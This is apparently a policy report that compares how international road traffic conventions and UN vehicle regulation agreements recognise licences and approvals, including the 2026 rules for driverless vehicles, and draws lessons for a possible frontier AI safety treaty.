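| United States | – | State licence with a translation or a 1949 permit (valid one year) | Temporary permit, up to three months |
| Germany | Home licence; a 1968 permit (valid up to three years) helps as a translation | – | Temporary permit, up to three months |
| Mainland China | Home licence, ideally with a translation; rules vary by state | Home licence with a translation | – |

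Chinese drivers can therefore drive more easily in Germany and California than German and Californian drivers can in China. Germany and California don't require China to reciprocate, because both benefit from visitors who rent cars and spend money. This resembles the coordination problem in the previous section.

### Ways around the split

#### Joining both conventions

The most thorough solution is to join both treaties, and states are still doing so. The 1949 convention had 97 parties in 2018, by Huang's count, and six more have joined since. Four of them, Lithuania, Croatia, Estonia and Bahrain, had already belonged to the 1968 convention for decades. Liechtenstein joined both on the same day in 2020, and Brunei joined only the 1949 convention. The new parties probably wanted access for their drivers to countries that never joined the 1968 convention, such as Japan and the United States.

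More states have gone in the other direction. The 1968 convention has gained 15 parties since Huang's count, including Thailand, Nigeria and Egypt, which were already parties to the 1949 one. A state can join a second treaty without persuading any other state to change treaties. The AI equivalent would be a middle power that accepts two sets of safety documents because its main partners use different ones. The burden would be small if both sets required similar evidence, but large if they required conflicting safeguards.

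#### Accepting foreign licences in domestic law

Germany's ordinance shows what a state can do alone. Japan does not recognise 1968 permits, but it similarly lets visitors drive on a German licence with an official Japanese translation. Neither government had to amend a treaty or ask the other's legislature to act.

The weakness is that a government can withdraw its acceptance at any time. In January 2013, a new Florida law began requiring foreign visitors to carry an international permit. The state's highway patrol decided not to enforce the law because it might breach the 1949 convention, and the legislature repealed the requirement within months. Canadians and Britons could point to the convention because their countries were parties, but Germans could not and benefited only because Florida dropped the rule for everyone.

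#### Making a deal with one partner

Visiting drivers are easier to accommodate than those who settle abroad. New residents eventually have to exchange their old licence for a local one, and the conventions do not require the new country to waive its tests. Many governments handle these exchanges through bilateral arrangements.

Germany has licence exchange agreements with individual American states, because the states issue the licences. A Texan who moves to Berlin can exchange a car licence without a test. Someone from Florida has to take the theory test, and a Californian has to take both the theory and road tests. The German ordinance lists the terms for each state. An agreement with the body that controls an activity may therefore be more useful than one with the government that signs treaties, although a California agency cannot make promises about federal policy.

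China has also preferred bilateral agreements to conventions. It signed an agreement with France in 2017 on recognising and exchanging driving licences, and has a reciprocal arrangement with the United Arab Emirates. Such agreements let China choose which countries' driving tests it accepts, but each one has to be negotiated separately. Linking every pair among 20 countries would take 190 agreements, while a single convention could cover all 20 if they joined it.

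#### Letting motoring clubs issue permits

The conventions allow a government to authorise an association to issue international permits. The US State Department has authorised two, the American Automobile Association and the American Automobile Touring Alliance. They check that the applicant has a valid state licence and enter the details in the standard booklet, but do not test anyone's driving. The federal government therefore does not need to set up an office to issue a document that depends entirely on state licences.

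However, a club cannot make a country recognize its permit. The permit helps an American in Germany because German law accepts it, but it does nothing in mainland China. Similarly, a private body that checked AI safety reports could put evidence into a common format, but each government would still decide whether that evidence was enough.

These methods work partly because the host country still controls its roads. Its police can stop foreign drivers, fine them or ban them from driving there again. The methods also work because the home country has tested the driver, and because a bad driver can hurt only a limited number of people.

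### Britain's late ratification

The United Kingdom signed the 1968 convention on the day it opened for signature but did not ratify it for almost 50 years. While the UK belonged to the European Union, EU law gave British drivers stronger rights in other member states than the convention did. After the Brexit vote, the UK could no longer count on those rights, and it could not rely on the 1949 convention in Germany, which was not a party to it.

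Britain deposited its ratification of the 1968 convention on 28 March 2018. The convention takes effect for a new party after a year, as the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Road Traffic* show, so it began to apply to Britain on 28 March 2019, one day before the country was originally due to leave the EU. On 26 February 2019, Britain extended the convention to Gibraltar, Guernsey and Jersey with 30 days' notice, so that it would take effect there at the same time.

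Joining the 1968 convention meant that Britain had to start registering larger trailers, so Parliament passed a law in 2018 to set up a scheme. Owners of commercial trailers over 750 kg, and of all trailers over 3.5 tonnes, had to pay £26 to register each one before taking it to a country that applied the convention. Britain also recorded reservations to several of the convention's traffic rules that differed from its own.

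The split between the treaties could have cost drivers money too. Government advice for a no-deal Brexit warned that someone driving through France to Spain might need two international permits, at £5.50 each. France would expect the 1968 version and Spain the 1949 one, because Spain had signed the later convention but not ratified it. In the end, EU countries generally let British visitors drive on a photocard licence alone, so any money drivers spent on permits was mostly a precaution.

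Britain managed because the 1968 convention was open to it and it had a year's notice. A state that lost access to another country's AI safety approvals might have no open treaty to join and no such notice. It would then need fallback arrangements in place before the political relationship changed.

### Where the split hurts most

Recognising a licence under two different treaties is fairly easy, but changing both treaties to allow for a new technology is much harder because their amendment rules are nearly opposite.

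Under the 1968 convention, the UN circulates a proposed amendment and parties have 12 months to object. If fewer than a third reject it, it takes effect six months later for all the others, including those that did not respond. A package of amendments proposed by Poland took effect this way in September 1993, but Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a rule about giving way to vehicles already on a motorway. They kept their own practice on that point and accepted most of the rest, and the other parties did not have to wait for them.

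Under Article 31 of the 1949 convention, an amendment needs acceptance from two thirds of the parties. With 103 parties, 69 governments would have to accept it explicitly, including many that have no particular interest in the subject. A government that does not reply has the same effect on the count as one that objects.

Automated driving tested both procedures. Both conventions require a moving vehicle to have a driver, who is expected to control it. These provisions raised doubts about whether the conventions allowed cars that steer or brake by themselves, and more serious doubts about cars with nobody at the wheel.

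In September 2014, the UN circulated amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the 1968 convention, which took effect in March 2016. A driver-assistance system now counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the UN's technical vehicle rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendments settled the legal position of many assistance systems but still assumed a human driver was present.

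Article 34 *bis*, which the UN circulated in January 2021 and which took effect in July 2022, went further. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only in the territory of the state whose law permits the system, so Germany can allow a driverless car on its roads without forcing Austria to admit it.

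The depositary's notes list only Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands as having written to accept Article 34 *bis*. The convention had about 85 parties by then. Four letters would have had no effect under the 1949 rules, but under this convention the other parties' silence was enough for the article to be accepted.

Supporters of the 1949 convention tried to make similar changes to it. In November 2015 and again in March 2016, the UN circulated proposals to amend Articles 8 and 22, which correspond to the two articles amended in the 1968 convention. It also circulated a separate proposal on registration numbers. By August 2026 the depositary's record showed no acceptance of any of these proposals, although it lists the acceptance of similar changes to the 1968 convention. Earlier proposals from Austria in 1962 and France in 1964 had failed because they did not meet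 the conditions of Article 31. The record contains no amendment to the 1949 convention that took effect.

The United States has let companies run driverless cars in cities such as San Francisco without waiting for a treaty amendment. Countries that belong only to the 1949 convention can read the word "driver" broadly, or treat a person or company responsible for the system as the driver. These readings work at home as long as nobody seriously challenges them. A company planning to send the same vehicle through several countries has less certainty, since each government may read the old text differently.

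The amendment clause could matter even more in a frontier AI treaty. After years of discussion, Article 34 *bis* took 18 months to go from circulation to legal effect. At the nine-month doubling time mentioned earlier, the performance of leading AI supercomputers would grow fourfold in that time. A computing threshold written into the main text of a treaty could be out of date before the first amendment took effect. Tacit acceptance with opt-outs would be quicker, but it suits definitions and test methods better than a halt on training, because a leading developer state could opt out of a stricter limit.

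### What the UN road safety forum can do

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) is responsible for both conventions. It belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva, but governments from other regions take part. Because WP.1 cannot make the two conventions' rules identical, it also issues guidance to the parties to either one.

Its older guidance includes two long collections of recommended practice, RE.1 for road traffic and RE.2 for signs and signals. In March 2017 it discussed a draft common understanding of how both conventions apply to automated driving, according to NRSO's *UNECE* (2017), a notice from a road safety observatory in Athens. In 2018 it adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, which recommends that these vehicles put road safety first, obey traffic rules and interact safely with other people on the road, and that users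 understand when they may have to take over.

Countries don't have to ratify such a resolution, so it covers the United States and Germany at the same time. It can also help a government justify a broad reading of the 1949 text. But it does not amend either convention, and a court or a foreign ministry can disagree with it. WP.1 needed a new instrument to provide a legally secure solution.

An expert group began work on a new instrument, on an ambitious timetable. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) gave the group until May 2022 to assess the safety problems, until that December to recommend a type of instrument and until May 2023 to draft an initial set of provisions, though a footnote allowed for delay. The programme, which experts from France, Germany and Sweden had proposed, left open how the new instrument would complement the 1949 and 1968 treaties.

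The group was still discussing how to organise its work in December 2024, when UNECE (2024) listed for its meeting a Swedish proposal to take the tasks one after another instead of in parallel. By February 2026, attention had moved to a new informal group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026) reported that WP.1 had approved this group's terms of reference, but did not mention a draft treaty or the earlier expert group. The UN's separate forum for vehicle design moved faster and approved technical rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

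The new group's leadership is still a good sign. Its co-chairs come from Japan and the United States, which belong only to the 1949 convention, and Switzerland, which belongs only to the 1968 one. Because the group is informal, they can work on the same traffic problem without deciding whose treaty should prevail. The two AI powers could do this too, but only if they shared an interest in the result. Cooperation on roads has at least survived other disagreements. Visitors could still use their licences after the United States cast the only vote against a UN declaration on cutting traffic deaths, a vote reported in Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths*.

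### Do the conventions reduce road deaths?

UN officials often present the conventions as a way to save lives. An article on the conventions' 50th anniversary by Kamyonum, a Turkish trucking site, quoted Jean Todt, then the UN's special envoy for road safety, calling their "lifesaving impact" the cornerstone of his recommendations. The article also reported that road deaths in Viet Nam fell from 15 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 9 in 2016.

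That is a fall of 40%, but accession to the 1968 convention cannot explain most of it. Viet Nam acceded in August 2014, and the convention took effect there a year later, when the nine-year period was almost over. Preparing to join may have encouraged earlier reforms, but the figures do not distinguish that influence from the effects of helmet rules, policing, better hospitals or changes in how people travelled. They also include no comparison with similar countries that did not join.

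No controlled study appears to isolate the effect of joining either convention on road safety. Comparing members with non-members would not isolate it, because richer countries tend to have safer roads for many other reasons. Road death rates also vary widely among countries under the same treaty. Japan and the United States both belong only to the 1949 convention, yet the recent American rate has been around 12 deaths per 100,000 people, roughly four times Japan's.

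A better study would follow countries for several years before and after they joined and compare them with similar countries that had not joined yet. The 15 accessions to the 1968 convention since 2018 would provide some cases, though some are too recent to show much. Researchers would also have to record what each government changed when it joined. When Britain ratified, it declared that its existing Highway Code already complied with "many" of the convention's traffic rules, and it opted out of others. Counting British ratification as a major safety reform would therefore overstate how much changed.

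## How WP.29 runs two vehicle agreements side by side

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a different UN forum, meets in Geneva three times a year and runs two agreements on how companies must build new vehicles. States write common rules under both agreements. Members of the 1958 Agreement also accept each other's approvals, while each member of the 1998 Agreement decides what to do with the rules. The EU, Japan and Russia belong to both agreements, while the United States and China belong only to the 1998 one.

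WP.29 is a useful model for frontier AI because both leading developer states help write its technical rules for an industry that matters a great deal to them. But neither has promised to accept another government's judgement on whether a product meets those rules.

Countries check new cars in two main ways. Under type approval, which the EU, Japan and China use, a public authority tests and approves a design before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States, Canada and South Korea use for car safety, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks and penalises afterwards. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys cars, tests them and can order a recall. For exhaust emissions, however, the US Environmental Protection Agency has to certify a model before anyone can sell it.

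The same experts draft the rules for both agreements. WP.29 has six permanent working parties, including one for lighting and one for automated vehicles. Before the EU joined the 1998 Agreement, the European Commission (1999) noted that the two agreements would share these working parties. Any UN member can take part, even if it has joined neither agreement, so an American engineer can help draft a headlamp rule that the United States has no plans to apply.

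### How a draft becomes a UN Regulation

The common rules under the 1958 Agreement are called UN Regulations. A government starts the process by sending WP.29 a written proposal, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the forum's own guide. If WP.29 takes the proposal on, a working party looks at the available technology, estimates the costs and benefits of different levels of strictness, and drafts a text. WP.29 reviews the draft and passes it to a committee of the Agreement's parties.

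At least half the parties must be present for the vote, and a draft Regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast. Under the current text of the Agreement, in effect since 2017, the parties then have six months to object (United Nations, 2016). If more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation does not take effect for any party. Otherwise it takes effect for all parties except those that objected or said they would not apply it yet.

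The EU can cast 27 votes, one for each member state. That is about two-fifths of the total, enough to block any UN Regulation. No other party can do this alone, which may make the Agreement less attractive to the United States and China.

Each party also chooses which Regulations to apply. Mongolia joined in April 2026 without excluding any, so all 184 existing Regulations took effect there on 28 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Cambodia, which had joined in February, declared that no Regulation would bind it until it gave further notice, according to the United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026). Andorra began with eight Regulations, and Uzbekistan accepted all but eleven. A party can start applying another Regulation with 60 days' notice and stop applying one with a year's notice.

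Amendments are harder to avoid. Only the parties that apply a Regulation vote on amending it, again with a four-fifths majority required, and they have another six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the amendment binds all of them, including those that voted against it. A party that cannot accept the amendment has to give a year's notice and leave the whole Regulation.

The Agreement has an exception for new technology. If a product does not fit an existing Regulation, a state can ask the other states applying that Regulation for permission to approve the product anyway, which takes a four-fifths vote. A common rule for frontier AI would need a similar exception, probably with a much faster decision.

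### One headlamp, from test to sale

Suppose a company in Stuttgart wants to sell its new headlamp in Europe and Japan. The headlamp falls under UN Regulation No. 149, which covers lamps that light the road. The company can apply to any party that issues approvals under that Regulation, and it chooses the Netherlands.

1. The Dutch authority checks that the factory can keep producing lamps identical to the design. It may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, as evidence.
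2. A laboratory that the authority has designated tests sample lamps using the methods in the Regulation.
3. If they pass, the authority issues an approval. The company marks each lamp with a circled E and the number 4, the code for the Netherlands.
4. The company certifies that every lamp it sells is identical to the approved one. It keeps testing production samples and stores the results for up to ten years.
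5. Japan, if it applies the same Regulation, must let the lamp onto its market. Article 3 forbids it to require any further testing, documentation, certification or marking.

If Japanese inspectors find lamps that do not match the approved type, they inform the Dutch authority, which must get the problem fixed. The company normally has three months to fix a technical fault before the Netherlands must withdraw the approval. In the meantime, Japan may ban the lamps after considering the effect on safety.

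Companies can choose where to apply for approval, so a lenient authority in one country could let poor products into all the others. This is a version of the weakest-link problem described earlier. The Agreement tries to control this risk by setting common standards for test laboratories and giving states the right to see the evidence behind another state's approval.

The Dutch approval has no legal force in the United States. The company would have to certify the lamp under the federal lighting standard, which has its own beam requirements. The European and American rules can differ widely. European drivers had used adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers, for years before NHTSA allowed them in 2022 with its own tests.

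### What a yes vote means under the 1998 Agreement

The United States, Japan and the European Community, which later became part of the EU, led the negotiations for the 1998 Agreement. Its common rules are called Global Technical Regulations (GTRs).

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) lets a party propose a global regulation that either combines existing national rules or is new. A committee of all the parties sends the proposal to a working party of experts, who must consider costs and benefits and explain why they rejected any alternatives. The regulation can include less demanding levels for countries that need them, particularly developing countries.

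The committee then votes by consensus, so a single objection blocks the rule, but an abstention does not. A party that objects must explain why in writing within 60 days, or its vote counts as a yes. If the vote succeeds, the GTR enters a list called the Global Registry.

Adding a GTR to the list does not change the law anywhere. A party that voted yes must put the GTR through its own rule-making process and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously", but it can reject the GTR if it gives its reasons within 60 days. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress then and every year until it decides. A party that abstained or missed the vote has none of these duties.

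A party can also let in products that meet the GTR without adopting it as law. Parties and their local governments may keep stricter rules, and no party has to accept another's approval. A party that has adopted a GTR can change or repeal it after giving notice and reasons.

If the parties agreed on a GTR for headlamps and both the United States and the EU adopted it in full, the Stuttgart company could sell one design in both markets instead of paying to develop two. It would still need an approval in Europe and have to self-certify the lamp in the United States.

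#### The clause that named three members

The negotiators wanted the largest car markets in the 1998 Agreement from the start. Article 11 required five parties for entry into force, including the European Community, Japan and the United States. If that had not happened within 15 months of the opening for signature, the Agreement could enter into force with eight parties, including at least one of those three.

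By the September 1999 deadline, the United States, Japan and Canada had joined, but the European Community had not completed its approval. It did so on 15 February 2000, which brought the number of parties to six, including all three named members. Under the original test, the Agreement would have entered into force in mid-March, but the fallback had replaced that test and required two more parties. Germany joined in May and Russia in July, and the Agreement entered into force on 25 August 2000.

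The fallback therefore delayed the Agreement's entry into force by about five months, although it would have helped if one of the three had refused to join. An AI treaty that named the United States and China could avoid this delay by letting either test bring it into force. But the fallback would not suit a limit on training, which needs both states to take part.

### Why the United States is outside the 1958 Agreement

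Car industry associations disagree about whether a country that uses self-certification, such as the United States, can join the 1958 Agreement. *How the UNECE is facilitating international trade*, from the German association VDA, says that self-certification is incompatible with type approval and fundamentally bars the United States from joining. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from the international carmakers' association OICA, says that a self-certifying country could join and apply UN Regulations, because its only obligation would be to accept approval certificates as proof that a product complies.

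The Agreement's text supports OICA. Article 1 describes self-certification as an alternative to type approval, and Article 2 requires only parties that work "largely through type approval" to grant approvals. South Korea, which self-certifies, joined in 2004 but declared at the time that no UN Regulation would bind it. Its membership therefore shows only that a self-certifying state can join.

The real obstacle to US membership is the duty to accept other parties' approvals, which OICA treats as a small matter. Under Article 3, a product approved by one party counts as meeting the national law of every other party that applies the same Regulation. If the United States applied the UN headlamp Regulation, it could keep its own standard but would also have to admit any lamp that the Netherlands had approved under the UN one. US law instead requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles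 meet federal safety standards, which NHTSA sets through public rule-making. Congress would probably have to change that law before a Dutch approval could be enough to make a lamp legal in the United States.

Amendments would cause further trouble. Once the United States applied a Regulation, other governments could change it by a four-fifths vote. The United States would then have to accept products that met the new version or give a year's notice to leave. NHTSA could not easily promise in advance to accept a rule it had not yet put out for public comment.

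The United States could avoid all this by joining the 1958 Agreement and applying no UN Regulations, as Viet Nam did in 2023. It would gain a vote on new Regulations, but it can already help draft them, and one vote would give it little influence when the EU has 27. Under the 1998 Agreement, it can already block any GTR it dislikes.

China's position is further evidence that self-certification is not the main problem. Like the United States, China has not joined the 1958 Agreement, even though it requires official approval before a car goes on sale, which makes its system much closer to Europe's. Both governments may also have political reasons for staying out, but both have kept the final decision on foreign products for themselves. An AI agreement would probably meet the same resistance whether it used government licences or developers' own declarations, because the harder issue is whether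 one state must treat another's safety finding as final.

### What the two agreements have produced

The 1958 Agreement had 62 parties in July 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*. The 1998 Agreement has 40, according to the United Nations' depositary record, *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*.

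| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 62 | 40 |
| Rules in 2019 | 149 UN Regulations | 20 GTRs |
| Rules in 2026 | 184 in April | Numbered up to 26 by November |
| Vote on a new rule | Four-fifths, then six months to object | Consensus |
| Duty to accept foreign approvals | Yes, under each Regulation a party applies | No |
| United States and China | Outside | Parties since before the end of 2000 |

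Thirty-four parties appear on the membership lists of both agreements. Only six belong to the 1998 Agreement alone, and one of those, Cyprus, applies UN Regulations as an EU member. The other five are Tajikistan, Canada, China, India and the United States. The last four have very large or closely connected car markets, and the 1998 Agreement's main achievement is therefore to bring them into the same rule-making process as everyone else.

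The 1998 Agreement has produced far fewer rules than the 1958 Agreement. The number of UN Regulations grew by 35 between the two counts, while the number of GTRs grew by about six. The need for consensus may explain part of the gap. But the 1958 Agreement is also 40 years older and splits its subjects into many separate Regulations, so the totals don't fairly measure how much each agreement has achieved.

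The two sets of rules also overlap. Parties to both agreements often put the technical content of a GTR into a UN Regulation, which comes with mutual recognition. The VDA says most of the first 13 GTRs entered the 1958 system this way. The EU and the United States can therefore agree on a test while keeping different rules about who has to accept the result.

### What happens to GTRs in American and Chinese law

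Counting the GTRs each country has adopted is difficult. Parties are supposed to report every year, but the WP.29 secretariat has complained that some do not, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. In November 2025 the secretariat had just received reports from China and India, and it reminded all parties of their duty to file, according to another GlobalAutoRegs record. A total would also be misleading, because a country can adopt only part of a GTR or may already have had a similar rule.

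The dates of individual rules are more informative. For the United States, they vary enormously.

| Subject of the GTR | Parties agreed it | US action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locks | November 2004 | Final rule, February 2007 | 2 years 3 months |
| Motorcycle brakes | November 2006 | Final rule, August 2012 | 5 years 9 months |
| Electronic stability control | June 2008 | Final rule, April 2007 | US rule came first |
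| Pedestrian protection | November 2008 | Proposal only, September 2024 | 15 years 10 months |
| Hydrogen vehicles | June 2013 | Final rules, January 2025 | 11 years 7 months |

The first GTR covered door locks, and US regulators had led the work on it. NHTSA's 2007 rule updated an existing American standard to match the GTR. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Door Locks and Door Retention Components* (2010) was still responding to requests to reconsider that rule, and it made further technical changes.

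Pedestrian protection went much more slowly. That GTR tests how badly the front of a car would injure the head or leg of someone it hit. The United States still has no such standard, according to the *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by ETSC, a European road safety group. NHTSA's 2024 proposal covered only head injuries. Cost is probably part of the reason, since a carmaker can strengthen a door latch fairly cheaply but may have to redesign the whole front of a pickup truck to protect pedestrians.

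It is easy to give a GTR too much credit, because the 1998 Agreement sometimes spread or aligned something that a major market had already decided to do. The United States issued its own rule on stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car skidding, 14 months before the parties agreed the common one. Europe's pedestrian safety rules began to apply in 2005, three years before the corresponding GTR.

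China adopted pedestrian protection rules gradually. It issued a voluntary national standard in 2009, a year after the GTR, and a mandatory one took effect in January 2025. It may be moving faster on driverless vehicles. *Automated driving global code greenlit*, in China Daily, reports that China's new mandatory standard follows the core of the 2026 GTR and adds further requirements. China Daily is a state newspaper, so the claim of full alignment needs checking against the final text.

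The record suggests that a state can vote for a common rule and then take more than a decade to act on it without breaking the Agreement. For frontier AI, the drafters would need to set a deadline for each government's domestic decision and a default that would apply if a government missed it. The United States might refuse to join on those terms. A more modest alternative is to let developers use the common test voluntarily while governments decide.

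### The differences between American and European cars

Almost three decades after the 1998 Agreement, carmakers still have to build different versions of their cars for the EU and the United States. ETSC lists several differences in the rules besides pedestrian protection. The EU has regulated bull bars, the metal frames some drivers fit to the front of their cars, since 2007, but the United States has no equivalent rule. Rear seat belt reminders became mandatory in the EU in 2021 and will become mandatory in the United States in September 2027.

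The costs can keep a model out of a market. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, gave Canada as an example in a submission to the Australian government. Canada follows US regulations, but small cars have a much larger share of the market there than in the US. European companies make many small cars, but the council says they cannot meet that demand because adapting the cars would cost too much.

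The total is hard to estimate. In a 2009 study for the European Commission, the consultancy Ecorys estimated that regulatory and other non-tariff barriers raised the cost of transatlantic car trade by about as much as a 26% tariff. That estimate is old, rests partly on business surveys, and covers more than safety rules. In 2015, Caroline Freund and Sarah Oliver of the Peterson Institute for International Economics used trade data instead, and estimated that harmonising the rules would increase transatlantic car trade by at least 20%. Neither figure directly measures the cost of redesigning a car.

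Removing these differences was one of the main aims of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade deal that the EU and the United States began negotiating in 2013. Carmakers on both sides wanted each government to accept cars built to the other's standards. They argued that the two sets of rules were about equally safe in practice, and the American Automotive Policy Council still describes them as equivalent "in broad terms".

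In a 2015 study commissioned by the carmakers' associations, researchers at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden found that cars built to EU rules protected people better in front and side crashes, while those built to US rules protected them better in rollovers. Two sets of rules can have similar overall results and still protect people from different dangers. If each side had accepted the other's standards in full, some buyers would have lost protection that their own government had required.

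The negotiators could have compared the standards one at a time and recognised those that matched, but this was slow, and the talks did not last long enough. They stalled in 2016 amid public opposition in Europe and disputes over issues such as investment and public procurement, and the EU declared its negotiating mandate obsolete in 2019. Cars were therefore only part of the reason for the failure. Because technical recognition was tied to a large trade deal, it also depended on settling the other disputes in the negotiations.

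The EU and the United States took up the idea again in August 2025, when they said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The statement did not change either side's safety law. To carry it out, regulators would still have to decide what to do about rules with no counterpart on the other side, such as Europe's pedestrian protection rules.

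## The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles: one technical text, two agreements

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the same technical rules for driverless vehicles under both of its agreements, as UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and as a GTR under the 1998 Agreement. The rules cover automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and signalling while switched on, but not assistance systems that leave a human driver in charge.

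The United States and China both voted for the rules, which cover driving systems that depend on AI. They can evidently agree on safety requirements for at least one kind of AI system, although Trump told the APEC leaders five months after the vote that his government opposed any robust regulation of AI.

### Two votes and a decade of drafting

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, according to CTV News. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for the GTR. Only Regulation 185 requires countries to recognise each other's approvals, so the United States and China could support the technical requirements without taking on that obligation.

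Even a vehicle approved under Regulation 185 may drive itself on public roads only where national traffic law allows it. Britain, for example, will require a separate authorisation under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the GTR together. Wu (2026), in *China Shapes First Global Rulebook for Self-Driving Cars*, reports that the work took more than 20 meetings. China's industry ministry said that China led the drafting of the technical background, guiding principles and technical rationale. Those parts mostly explain the requirements rather than set them, and the ministry has an obvious interest in playing up China's role. But China did hold influential posts, as vice-chair of GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, and as co-chair of a group on what the systems must be able to do.

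According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Canada's delegate traced work on the rules back ten years, to early groups on automatic steering and intelligent transport. WP.29 set up GRVA in 2018. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) reports five years of work on the draft regulations themselves. In late 2023 GRVA's chair proposed writing the GTR and the UN Regulation together by 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the experts met that deadline.

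Older UN Regulations assumed a human driver, so at the same June session the parties to the 1958 Agreement also adopted 92 amendments to make them work for automated vehicles, including those with no steering wheel or pedals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists these amendments alongside the two new texts.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules first require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for assigning responsibility, looking for hazards and correcting mistakes. The system must cover a vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. It must also cover suppliers, because a fault in a bought-in sensor can be as dangerous as one in the manufacturer's own software.

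The manufacturer must then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case describes the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as road types, speed limits, weather and light, and must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" in those conditions. For example, a company might claim that its taxi can avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van on a city street. It would argue that the sensors detect the person early enough for the brakes to work, and cite test results for the sensors and the brakes.

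Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation lets a manufacturer try thousands of variations on a dangerous situation without hurting anyone, but the results are unreliable if the simulated sensors or pedestrians behave unrealistically. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulations are credible and explain their limits.

The rules require driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. But the rules do not define the standard numerically. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats it as a general concept and lets each manufacturer choose and explain a method. A company could compare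 its system with a model of a reference driver, or list the behaviours expected of a good driver and test for them.

Regulators can at least check such claims against crash records, although this takes a lot of driving. Suppose competent drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. The Department for Transport cites research by the US robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is strong evidence about injuries, which are fairly common, but it covers less than a fifth of the distance needed for deaths in the example.

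Once vehicles are on the road, they must record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it available in a standard format. The manufacturer must monitor the vehicles' performance, investigate serious incidents, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The reporting threshold is contentious. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and driverless vehicle developers in the United States, complained that the January draft's "medical attention" test could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy.

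The text has few pass-or-fail limits. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March that the rules relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Governments can agree on such a text more easily, but much then depends on who reviews the safety case. The international motoring federation, the FIA, is similarly cautious in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), which calls the rules a beginning and real-world performance the true test.

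### Who checks the manufacturer's work

Type approval and self-certification put different people in charge of checking each requirement.

| Requirement | Who checks under type approval | Who checks under self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The authority audits it before approval | The manufacturer, unless national law adds an outside audit |
| Safety case | The authority assesses it before approval | The manufacturer; the regulator may review it later if national law allows |
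| Simulation, track and road tests | The authority judges their credibility and may run its own tests | The manufacturer; the regulator can test vehicles already on sale |
| Human-driver benchmark | The authority decides whether the comparison is convincing | The manufacturer decides |
| Data recording | The authority checks it before approval | The manufacturer certifies it |
| Reports after deployment | The authority reviews them and can withdraw approval | The regulator reviews them and can order a recall |

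The self-certification column shows how a country that adopted the GTR could apply it. The United States has not adopted it and has no comprehensive federal safety rule for automated driving. But manufacturers must already report certain crashes to NHTSA, which applied in 2026 to renew that requirement in a lighter form.

The drafters tried to make one text fit both systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* shows that they proposed replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" in a paragraph of the GTR. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the draft still called for a review before deployment, which is in effect type approval. It said NHTSA lacked the legal authority, staff and facilities for such reviews. The neutral wording helped both groups of countries vote yes, but it did not settle how self-certifying states would apply the rule.

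Two type-approval authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. GRVA has been preparing shared guidance on what evidence to expect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Authorities will probably need it most for the human-driver benchmark.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The United Nations (2026) received the draft from the Agreement's committee on 28 July and notified the parties on 30 July, which started the six-month period for objections. GRVA's secretary also told AFP that he expected January 2027. UN News reported in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly a month, but that timing does not apply to Regulation 185.

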